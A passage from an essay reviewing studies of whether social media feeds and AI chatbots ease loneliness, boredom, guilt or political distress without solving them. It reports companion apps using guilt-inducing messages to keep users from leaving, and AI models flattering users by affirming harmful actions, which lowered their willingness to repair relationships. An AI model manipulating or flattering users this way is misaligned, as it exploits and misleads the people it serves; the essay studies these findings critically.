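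Two newer experiments changed people's feeds for longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users across three platforms for six months. Hostility between political sides fell by 0.03 standard deviations on average. People also spent less active time on Facebook, although according to the paper's full title, engagement was not sacrificed. The X experiment shows that a feed can change its users' views, as the previous section's notation allows, but neither experiment shows that relief weakens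 repair.

### Feeds as relief

Boredom is the discomfort that feeds are most obviously meant to relieve. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, Tam and Inzlicht cite surveys in which boredom increased among young people between 2008 and 2020, although Bloom thinks phones have made it rare. Tam and Inzlicht ran seven experiments with 1,223 people to test whether the way people watch videos might partly explain the increase.

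Boredom makes people switch videos more often. Adults given ten minutes with a set of dull videos skipped to the next one a median of eight times, compared with four times for interesting videos. When 231 students imagined watching with and without the option to skip, 81% preferred to have it, and the group predicted on average that it would make them less bored. In the remaining experiments, people watched or read with and without the option to switch, then rated their boredom from 1 to 7.

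| What people watched or read | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching |
|---|---|---|
| Short videos (students) | 3.26 | 3.72 |
| One long video, with or without skipping ahead (students) | 3.02 | 3.47 |
| Their own choice on YouTube (students) | 2.49 | 2.74 |
| Online articles (adults of varied ages) | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| Short videos (adults of varied ages) | 2.38 | 2.40 |

Switching made the students more bored, though the YouTube effect was small and disappeared in a second analysis. Switching made no overall difference to the adults' boredom. In the first two of these experiments, neither way of watching left people significantly more or less bored than at the start.

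Switching videos, then, did not relieve the students' boredom. That may be more profitable than relieving it, because a viewer who is still bored has a reason to try another video, though also a reason to close the app. But the sessions lasted ten minutes and gave the students nothing more worthwhile to do, so they can't show whether anyone put off solving a problem, only that students enjoyed the time less when they switched.

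Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on leaving social media, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. Before the 2020 US election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Those who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Both gains are small compared with the average benefit of a psychological intervention, which one meta-analysis they cite puts at 0.27.

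People did not feel worse without the feeds, which suggests that the feeds had not been relieving much distress. Leaving also didn't free people to deal with their lives offline, since most of the time saved from Facebook, and all of the time saved from Instagram, went to other smartphone apps. But the experiment tested one app at a time, and the replacements may have provided whatever comfort the original did, so it can't rule out that phones as a whole make people less likely to act. A later section reports a comparable experiment in which people gave up AI.

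Making a feed milder doesn't reliably make it more comforting. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) gave 664 people a browser extension that, for some of them, hid rude or disrespectful posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations, and their loneliness increased by 0.34. Hiding a similar share of posts at random did not have these effects. The researchers suspect that unpleasant posts often come from people with whom users feel connected, so hiding them also removes some company. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts.

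People felt worse when this experiment removed something unpleasant, so it doesn't show relief or lost time. The researchers also found no evidence that users compensated by changing their behaviour. Cacioppo's theory predicts that lonelier people would look for company, at least at first, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

### Staying because everyone else does

People may keep using a product that they wish didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students in which the answers had real consequences. TikTok and Instagram made their users better off by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but worse off once the researchers counted the harm of being left out.

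According to an early brief on the working paper *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students wanted 59 dollars to leave TikTok if their network stayed, but would pay 28 dollars for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram the figures were 47 and 10 dollars. Much of the 59 dollars is compensation for being the only one missing, so that figure alone makes TikTok seem more valuable to students than it is.

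Opening TikTok eases a student's fear of missing out, but her presence there adds slightly to everyone else's. The relief therefore keeps the problem going, though it doesn't seem to weaken anyone's wish to solve it, since many of these students would pay for a solution. They can't solve it by leaving on their own. They lack a way to act together, such as a school-wide agreement, and being more unhappy about TikTok wouldn't give them one.

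### Better games and fewer hours of work

Gaming is the closest case to relief that weakens efforts to solve the underlying problem. Since 2004, working hours had fallen more for men aged 21 to 30 than for older men. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) examines whether better games and other recreational computing had made time without work more attractive to the younger men. The paper uses time diaries to estimate how people divide extra leisure among activities. It treats any increase in young men's computing time beyond what their extra leisure could explain as evidence that computing had become more enjoyable.

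Aguiar and colleagues report that young men's recreational computing rose from 3.3 to 5.9 hours a week between 2004–07 and 2014–17, while their total leisure rose from 61.0 to 63.3 hours. They watched 1.7 fewer hours of television a week, but their socialising barely changed, from 7.8 to 7.7 hours, so the extra computing doesn't seem to have taken much time from friends. In the working-paper version, Aguiar and colleagues calculated that improvements in computing explained roughly half of the increase in leisure and would be expected to reduce hours of paid work by 1.5% to 3.0%, or 36 to 72 minutes of a 40-hour week.

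If being out of work is the problem, games that make it more pleasant also make finding a job less urgent. That fits the argument, but so does the simpler explanation that some men prefer games to an extra hour's pay and have no problem to solve. The calculation relies on a model of how people choose, not on an experiment. To count this as a case of relief getting in the way of a solution, one would need to know that the men were unhappy without work and looked for it less because games cheered them up. Television in East Germany, covered in a later section, is a closer test of whether entertainment makes people less discontented.

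### How chatbot companies make money

ChatGPT had no advertising business until 2026. Its ad platform launched in February and had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the platform's revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. The rate was $3 billion by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though that figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak and may not last. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even $3 billion a year is less than $3 per user.

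Ads give OpenAI a reason to want people back, because every conversation is another chance to show one. But OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or looking for a job. An advertiser would probably pay more to reach the worker when she is looking for a new job than when she wants sympathy. Advertising may therefore reward practical help when the solution is something to buy or apply for, but not when it is something nobody advertises, such as a complaint to the personnel department.

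EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a language model reads the conversation to suggest suitable ads, while a separate system writes the reply. This separation should make it harder for an advertiser to influence what ChatGPT tells the worker. But OpenAI still has an incentive to bring her back tomorrow, and it still chooses how to train the model and which version to release.

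OpenAI also earns money from consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and usage-based fees from developers. A flat subscription gives the company a reason to seek renewals rather than long conversations, since each extra reply costs it money and brings in no more revenue. Businesses mostly pay to get tasks done and can compare the results with a competitor's, so OpenAI has a reason to solve their problems. That incentive doesn't necessarily extend to their employees' problems, since an employer might be happy with an assistant that calms a worker down before she complains.

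This mixture of income gives a general-purpose chatbot company only a weak reason to leave any particular problem unsolved. A company that sells only companionship has a stronger reason, because a customer who finds enough human company may cancel.

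## Companion chatbots and loneliness

Even if companies have an incentive to keep customers lonely, their companion chatbots may not have that effect. Researchers have studied loneliness more closely than any other case of comfort from AI. They have tested whether chatbots relieve it and whether people then do less to find company, as Bloom predicted.

### Relief after a conversation

Talking to a companion chatbot makes people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in user reviews of companion apps, then tested it in experiments. A session with a companion eased loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review of research on these apps, adds that a session eased loneliness more than watching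 YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant. People still felt relief after a week of daily use, but it didn't build up from one session to the next. Feeling heard mattered more to this relief than how well the chatbot conversed.

This supports the premise about relief, at least for an evening, since nobody gains a friend in such a session. It's less clear how temporary relief would affect a person's motives. If the lonely man in the new city wakes up as lonely as he was the morning before, he has just as much reason to look for friends that day. But people often meet friends in the evening, and a nightly chat would ease his loneliness at the hours when he might have phoned someone.

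### Trials lasting weeks

New university students are good test subjects because many have left their old friends behind and can still make new ones. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another student chosen at random, some texted a warm and supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about their day.

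UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. Those who texted Sam, the chatbot, ended up as lonely as those who kept the journal. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that chats with Sam improved bad moods straight afterwards, and that Sam's messages contained more empathy than the peers' did. But the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and the researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of the students who texted a peer exchanged contact details at the end.

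The trial gives little reason to hope that chatbots will cure loneliness, but it doesn't show that they prolong it. If Sam's comfort had kept students from making friends, those students should have ended up lonelier than the journal writers, and they didn't. But two weeks may be too short for such a difference to appear, and most of the students were rarely lonely to begin with. The students who texted each other had also met briefly in person, so comparing them with the students who texted Sam was not quite fair.

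In another trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked people directly whether they wanted company. The 183 adults spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in how they rated their social lives. On days 7 and 14, however, the chatbot users expressed a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company, averaging about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 there was no significant difference.

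If chatbots weaken the desire for company, we would expect the opposite result. This is only mild evidence against the idea, because someone who says she wants support "right now" might want it from the app. Not many of these volunteers took to Replika, either. In a survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing word games.

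The largest of these trials, by Fang and colleagues (2025), had no comparison group without AI. As Guingrich and Graziano describe it, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. This is the pattern we would expect if ChatGPT made loneliness easier to bear without solving it, but both changes were tiny and might have happened without ChatGPT. People who talked to it for longer tended to be lonelier, less social and more emotionally dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to talk, and lonelier people may have wanted to talk more.

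One trial has a follow-up after a year. In 2024, researchers asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) reports a survey of 114 of these participants in August 2025. Those who had been asked to talk to a chatbot were somewhat lonelier than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. A few weeks of assigned use seems to do little lasting good or harm, but this may not hold for people who choose to use a companion app and keep using it.

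### Following users for a year

Surveys can follow such people for longer, although they can't easily show what causes what. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*

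The researchers tested whether chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted chatbot use, and the results depended on how they measured loneliness. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected. So the study's evidence that chatbots make people lonelier comes from one question. The researchers call their analysis exploratory. Folk cautioned in comments to 404 Media against calling the pattern a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be both making them lonelier and leading them to use chatbots.

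Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tried to trace the step in between. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Once the researchers took account of later use and earlier well-being, use at the start did not directly predict well-being at the end. But the people who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying these two links gives the size of the indirect effect. For intensity of use, it is

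$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02.$$

Someone one standard deviation more involved with chatbots than average would score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being through this route. The figures for using chatbots for companionship and for confiding in them were the same size.

Even this tiny effect may not be causal. The researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use and well-being it is supposed to link. Someone whose closest friends moved away in the spring might see fewer people, then feel worse, then turn to chatbots. Almost 63% of the original group also dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could not correct for differences they had not measured.

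### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of cause, because its experiment took AI away from people who already used it. The experiment ran from May to July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

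Few of these people used AI for company. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their conversation topics. The table shows the differences between the 14-day and one-day groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
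| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew significantly over the two weeks |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If the groups started out equally lonely, a randomly chosen person who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time. Mood and general well-being showed no clear change. Zhao and colleagues note that longitudinal studies of similar length, including one by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), have also found limited evidence that AI use changes psychological well-being.

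However, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again. Its members said they were using AI less than the other group, but ChatGPT records from about half of all participants showed no significant difference. The people who gave up AI saw more of other people, whereas those who gave up Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election spent most or all of the time they saved on other apps.

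The results call for caution because participants knew what they had given up, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to socialise more. Dropout was also uneven, with about 86% of the 14-day group completing the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of giving up AI. However, the main results remained when the researchers adjusted for uneven dropout.

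Taken at face value, the experiment shows that ordinary AI use makes people slightly lonelier, which is a real cost. But it doesn't support the argument about relief. If ChatGPT had been dulling these people's loneliness, they should have felt lonelier without it, and that feeling should then have driven them to find company. Instead they became less lonely. (An average over two weeks could hide a bad first day or two.)

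A more mundane explanation is that people who can't ask an AI ask each other. Participants described getting recipes from relatives and brainstorming with colleagues. Such exchanges provide company as a by-product, just as someone using a chatbot for work can end up getting emotional support from it. The written answers only partly support this explanation. About 8% mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 19% described seeking more interaction in general. Another 42% reported little or no change.

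### Three ways to end up with less company

The lonely man could see less of other people for at least three reasons. The chatbot might comfort him enough that he wants company less. He might want to see friends as much as ever but spend his evenings on the app until it is too late to go out. Or he might lose incidental contact with people, for example by asking an assistant how to fill in an expenses form instead of asking a colleague who would have shown him and then invited him to lunch.

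The argument about relief applies only when a chatbot weakens someone's desire for company. A tedious app can take up an evening without comforting anyone, and an assistant can answer questions about expenses without changing how anyone feels. The remedies also differ. Suggesting that the user ask a colleague might restore some incidental contact, but it would do little for someone who no longer wanted company.

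Most of the studies can't tell these mechanisms apart.

| Study | Weaker desire for company | Displaced time | Fewer incidental contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Not directly | No, since every task was brief | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Yes, by asking | No, since both groups spent similar time on their task | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Not directly | Total socialising only, with no group free of AI | Not separately |
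| Folk and Dunn | Not separately | Not separately | Not separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Partly, from one report of in-person time | Not separately |
| Zhao and colleagues | Only through written answers | Yes, from daily reports | Partly, through written answers |

In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how many minutes a day they used AI made no difference. This fits a change in habits better than a loss of time. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years may have lost the habit of asking people things, even if each question to the chatbot takes only a minute. If displaced time were the main problem, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping.

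### What users say about wanting company

The clearest evidence that AI can weaken the desire for company comes from users' own accounts. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI. At least eight said relying on the AI had made them less motivated to engage with friends and family. They pointed out that friends can't always reply at once. One said that when she sees beautiful scenery or delicious food, she now wants to send a picture to her AI partner first.

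Some of the 16 young adults Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* gave similar accounts. One woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, whom she called "probably the biggest victim". Another felt she had already experienced an ideal relationship with her AI partner, and thought she could accept a marriage without love if her family arranged one. She may have acquired an adaptive preference, or may never have cared much about romance in marriage.

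These users also differ from the ChatGPT users in what happens when they stop. The woman who could accept a loveless marriage found it hard to stay away from her AI partner for even a few days. A man who stopped because he felt ashamed became lonely and went back. This is what one would expect if the chatbot had relieved their loneliness without ending it. When the loneliness returned, it did prompt both of them to act, but they went back to the app instead of going out to meet people.

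Interviews can't show how common this is, or what these people would have done without AI. People who fall in love with chatbots are an unusual group, and some may already have been losing interest in other people. A 28-day study that researchers ran with OpenAI found some supporting evidence in a wider group. People who talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day ended with a 10.3% lower preference for seeking support from humans and an 11.6% higher preference for seeking it from AI. But someone may take their troubles to a chatbot to avoid burdening their friends, and still want to spend time with them.

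The evidence conflicts. In a controlled trial, Replika temporarily increased people's wish for company, while committed users of such apps report that their wish has shrunk. Both findings could be true if using an unfamiliar app for ten minutes a day reminds people of the company they are missing, but using an app they love for a year makes up for it.

### Using AI to escape

People's reasons for using AI may help predict who develops problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. In 2024, Suh and colleagues asked their participants how much they used AI for practical purposes, entertainment, company or escape (avoiding stress, responsibility or other problems). They measured problematic use a year later.

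All four escape motives predicted problematic AI use. People who had reported any of them scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use than those who had reported none. How often people used AI accounted for 17% of the link between escape and problematic use, while using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 52%. Practical motives also predicted problematic use, mainly among people who had come to use AI for emotional purposes as well.

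Few people reported serious problems. The average score was 1.62, and only seven of the 114 scored above the midpoint. The researchers measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey. Their adapted scale for problematic use counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of a problem, so the two measures may overlap by definition.

Escape is the motive closest to making a problem easier to bear without solving it. If the worker opens a chatbot to avoid thinking about her complaint, she puts off writing it for at least that evening. But the study measured trouble controlling use, which is closer to addiction, and didn't measure whether people ever dealt with what they were avoiding.

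### A secure base

Comfort from a chatbot might also help people find company. In attachment theory, which was first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, a *secure base* is someone whose reliable support gives a person the confidence to explore. A toddler who knows where her father is sitting will wander further across the playground. Similarly, the lonely man may be more willing to risk an awkward conversation with another person if he can count on a kind one with the chatbot afterward.

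De Freitas cites a six-week study in which users of a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than people who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. Guingrich and Graziano report that people assigned to talk to chatbots for five weeks in 2024 came to like spending time with other people more. Still, De Freitas considers the evidence that companions act as a secure base more tentative than the evidence that they provide comfort, partly because researchers rarely compare chatbots with other kinds of support.

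For some interviewees, talking to a chatbot was useful practice for dealing with people. One young woman told Chen and Hiniker that her relationship with an AI had been "a trial run". It gave her pep talks before she started college, and she later made many good friends she might otherwise have felt too awkward to approach. In the study by Pang and colleagues, a woman who had left a violent partner learned from talking to her AI companion to stay calm when people complained to her at work. But another of Chen and Hiniker's participants had grown so used to being comforted by a chatbot that she found it hard to comfort anyone else.

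Pang and colleagues propose that this variety arises because AI amplifies the emotional course a person is already on, so that people who are recovering recover faster and people who are withdrawing withdraw further. This is plausible, but it could explain any outcome after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to judge which course people were on before they started using the chatbot.

Some companion apps undermine a secure base by making it hard to leave. De Freitas describes an audit of five major platforms, all of which used manipulative messages when people tried to say goodbye, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" Someone who stays out of guilt is looking after the chatbot, and De Freitas suggests that people may give an app the care they would otherwise give to friends. Users could then lose company even if the app gave them no comfort. The students who texted Sam showed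 it little empathy, so this may apply only to users who are already attached to a companion, or to apps that plead with them to stay.

### People who already have friends

Companion chatbots may help people who have plenty of company and harm people who have little. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a paper with a similar argument that Zhang Qiyang and two colleagues in Singapore published in September. In their view, people with strong families and friendships use AI companions to supplement human contact, perhaps by rehearsing a difficult conversation, while isolated people use them to replace it and may lose social skills through lack of practice. The paper organises existing evidence and reports no new trial.

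In 2002, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues reported a similar pattern with the early internet. Going online predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. As SmarterArticles points out, those isolated users could at least meet other people online, which isn't possible through a companion chatbot.

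There is less direct evidence for AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, 2025) found that the link between AI companionship and well-being varied with how people used chatbots and with their social lives offline. The study surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated data (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*). Users with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the app. But isolated people tend to have lower well-being with or without a chatbot, so a one-time survey can't show how much of the difference in well-being the chatbot caused.

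Guingrich and Graziano looked for such a divide in their trial and didn't find one. They sorted the Replika users by loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures, and the 31 more vulnerable people reported no greater effect on their relationships than the other 47. With groups that small, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The idea that isolated people have the most to lose seems to contradict Bloom's exception for people whom nobody visits. Both views can be right, because people are isolated for different reasons. The person with dementia in Bloom's example has little chance of making friends with or without a chatbot, whereas the man in the new city could meet people any evening he chose to go out. A survey that only counted friends would put them in the same group.

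## Whether calmer people act less

The chatbot trials covered only one kind of action, seeking company. Psychologists have also tested, mostly without AI, whether people do less about politics, guilt and quarrels when they feel calmer. Many of their studies use *reappraisal*, changing how one feels about an event by thinking about it differently. The worker reappraises when she decides that her manager must be under pressure from head office. A chatbot that offers her a kinder view of her day is helping her reappraise.

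### Clinton voters after the 2016 election

Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, studied 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters in six samples. In every sample, people who reappraised more took or planned less political action, such as protesting, donating or contacting representatives. On average, action was 0.21 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of reappraisal. The link was weakest, at 0.09, among 145 people who reported in January 2017 what they had actually done since December. That result was not statistically significant, although it was under a second method better suited to data with many zeros.

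A weakness of these correlations is that people who cared less about the election would have found it easier to feel better about it and would also have protested less. Adjusting for how liberal or conservative people were reduced the average link to 0.16.

The last two samples, 600 people in all, took part in experiments. They watched a two-minute news clip about Donald Trump's first 100 days in office. The researchers asked half of them to think about it in a less upsetting way, for instance by telling themselves that in 20 years "it will be a blip". They asked the other half to immerse themselves in their feelings.

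| Average score | First experiment, reappraisal | First experiment, comparison | Second experiment, reappraisal | Second experiment, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1 to 7) | 3.71 | 4.22 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Planned political action (0 to 88) | 16.54 | 14.94 | 16.93 | 16.55 |

Reappraisal made people feel better, and they planned to do slightly more rather than less, though neither difference in their plans was close to statistical significance (p = 0.30 and p = 0.81).

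Ford and colleagues still describe the experiments as evidence that reappraisal can hinder action, because they found a significant *indirect effect*. The total effect $c$ of the instruction to reappraise splits into two parts:

$$c = ab + c'.$$

Here $a$ is the instruction's effect on negative emotion, and $b$ is how much planned action rises with negative emotion among people who received the same instruction. The indirect effect is $ab$, and $c'$ is the rest of the instruction's effect on planned action. In standard deviations, the first experiment gives roughly $0.12 = -0.09 + 0.21$ and the second $0.03 = -0.06 + 0.09$. If feeling better did reduce how much people planned to do, something else about the instruction increased it by more.

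The researchers suggest that some people resented being told how to feel, or wanted to prove that they were still active citizens. The wording may also have contributed, since one suggestion in the first experiment was to see the presidency as a "wake-up call", which is close to a call to action. The researchers dropped that suggestion from the second experiment, where the two groups' plans differed less.

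The indirect effect is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers randomly assigned the instruction but not the emotion, so $b$ is another correlation, and people who care more about politics probably get more upset and take more action. But the experiments don't show that reappraisal is harmless either. The pooled 95% confidence interval for the total effect runs from −0.08 to +0.24 standard deviations, which just includes the decrease implied by the indirect effect.

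### Politics day by day

Ford, Feinberg and colleagues followed this up with diary studies in *The Political is Personal* (2023). Each evening, participants described a political event they had been thinking about, how it made them feel and how motivated they were to act. One study followed 198 people for two weeks and the other 811 people for three, during the 2019 impeachment investigation of Trump.

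People were more motivated on days when politics upset them more, and less motivated on days when they managed to reappraise or distract themselves. The changes were tiny. In the larger study, motivation averaged only 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 6, and each extra point of success went with a drop of 0.02 points for reappraisal and 0.03 for distraction. Even someone who went from no success at reappraisal to complete success would be only about 0.12 points less motivated that day.

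A different strategy, emotional acceptance, seemed to avoid the trade-off. It means treating a feeling as a natural response to a stressful situation instead of trying to get rid of it. Ford recommends it in the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*. In the larger diary study, people who were better at acceptance reported slightly better psychological well-being but not significantly less negative emotion, and their motivation didn't differ significantly. Acceptance may therefore preserve the motive to act because it leaves the distress in place. An assistant that only told the worker her anger made sense might do her some good without relieving her anger.

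In the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?*, Ford mentions hope, compassion and belonging to a group that values political action as things besides distress that get people to act. She also describes students from the high school in Parkland, Florida, where a shooting took place. They said they wanted to stay angry so they would keep pressing for gun control. Ford thinks this can work but calls it "a heavy burden" over a long period.

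### Guilt and making amends

Relief from guilt benefits the person who hurt someone, but if it makes them less likely to make amends, the person they hurt loses out. Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal studied this in eight experiments with more than 1,400 people, reported in *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2021).

*Got Guilt?*, from the Foster School of Business, describes the first experiment, in which participants wrote about either something that made them feel guilty or the previous day. They then listened to one of two recordings. One guided them to focus on the sensation of breathing, and this meditation reduced guilt. *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022), from the University of Washington, describes another experiment, in which participants divided a hypothetical $100 among a birthday gift for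 someone they had wronged, a charity for flood victims and themselves. Those who had meditated gave about 17% less to the person they had wronged.

This is better evidence for the fourth premise than the Clinton studies, because willingness to make amends itself fell. The meditation also gave participants no information about who was in the right, so a change of feeling is the most likely explanation. But no real money changed hands in the gift task, and people chose while they were still calm, so they might still apologise the next day.

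According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Meditating away guilty conscience*, loving-kindness meditation, which increases feelings of love and attention to others, relieved stress without reducing the desire to make amends. So people can feel better and still want to put things right, at least if what soothes them also reminds them of the person they hurt.

Ford and colleagues describe two experiments with a bargaining game that suggest reappraisal affects both how people respond to unfairness and how fairly they treat others. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. In one experiment, players who reappraised accepted more unfair offers. In the other, players who reappraised made more unfair offers because they felt less guilt. Accepting an unfair offer may be sensible, since refusing it leaves the player with nothing,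 but it also lets the other player's unfairness go unpunished.

### Flattery in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test involving AI. The researchers first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deception, illegality or other harm. If people affirmed 40 actions out of 100, the models would affirm about 60.

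In an example from The Decoder, someone who had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no bins asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply on Reddit said that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home. OpenAI's GPT-4o sided with the user, called their intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park. Even the least sycophantic of the 11 models affirmed users far more often than humans did. These models are now old, but that doesn't change how flattery affects people.

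Cheng and colleagues tested those effects in three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's reply, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a live model. In both cases the AI either readily took their side or didn't. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that participants whose AI readily took their side were 28% less willing to repair the relationship in the imagined conflicts and 10% less willing after a single conversation about a real one. The 10% figure is more relevant here because people who ask a chatbot for advice usually have a real conflict in mind.

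Participants nevertheless rated the flattering model's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. This supports both the third and fourth premises. A developer who trained on these ratings would favour the model that left more quarrels unresolved.

It's less clear that comfort was responsible. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so users may have come away with a more one-sided picture of the quarrel, which would be closer to deception than to relief. The flattery may also have eased their guilt, as the meditation did. The study compared the flattering AI with a more candid one, not with having no advice, so the candid AI may explain part of the gap by making people more willing to apologise.

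Repairing a relationship isn't always the right goal either. If the worker described her quarrel with her manager, a balanced assistant might encourage her to see his side and make peace, even though she needs him to stop.

### Calm can change which action people choose

Studies that count protests and donations may miss a change in what people want to achieve. In *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts?* (2013), Halperin, Porat and colleagues asked some Israeli participants to reappraise before they saw information about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that was likely to anger them. These participants supported conciliatory policies more, and aggressive policies less, than a comparison group.

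The researchers then repeated the test with a real event, the Palestinian bid for recognition at the United Nations. Participants trained in reappraisal were more conciliatory than the comparison group both one week and five months after the training. Reduced negative emotion helped explain the difference both times. Unlike the Clinton experiments, this study found that the training changed the outcome itself.

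The study measured people's support for policies, not their actions, and whether a conciliatory policy repairs the conflict is a separate political question. But anger can motivate actions that make a problem worse. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that it can lead to violence, and cite other work in which reappraisal reduced aggression between groups. The same may be true in private life. A furious worker might send her manager an insulting message at midnight, which he could then use against her. If a chatbot calmed her down first, she would do less that night but might write a better complaint in the morning.

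### Distress that prevents action

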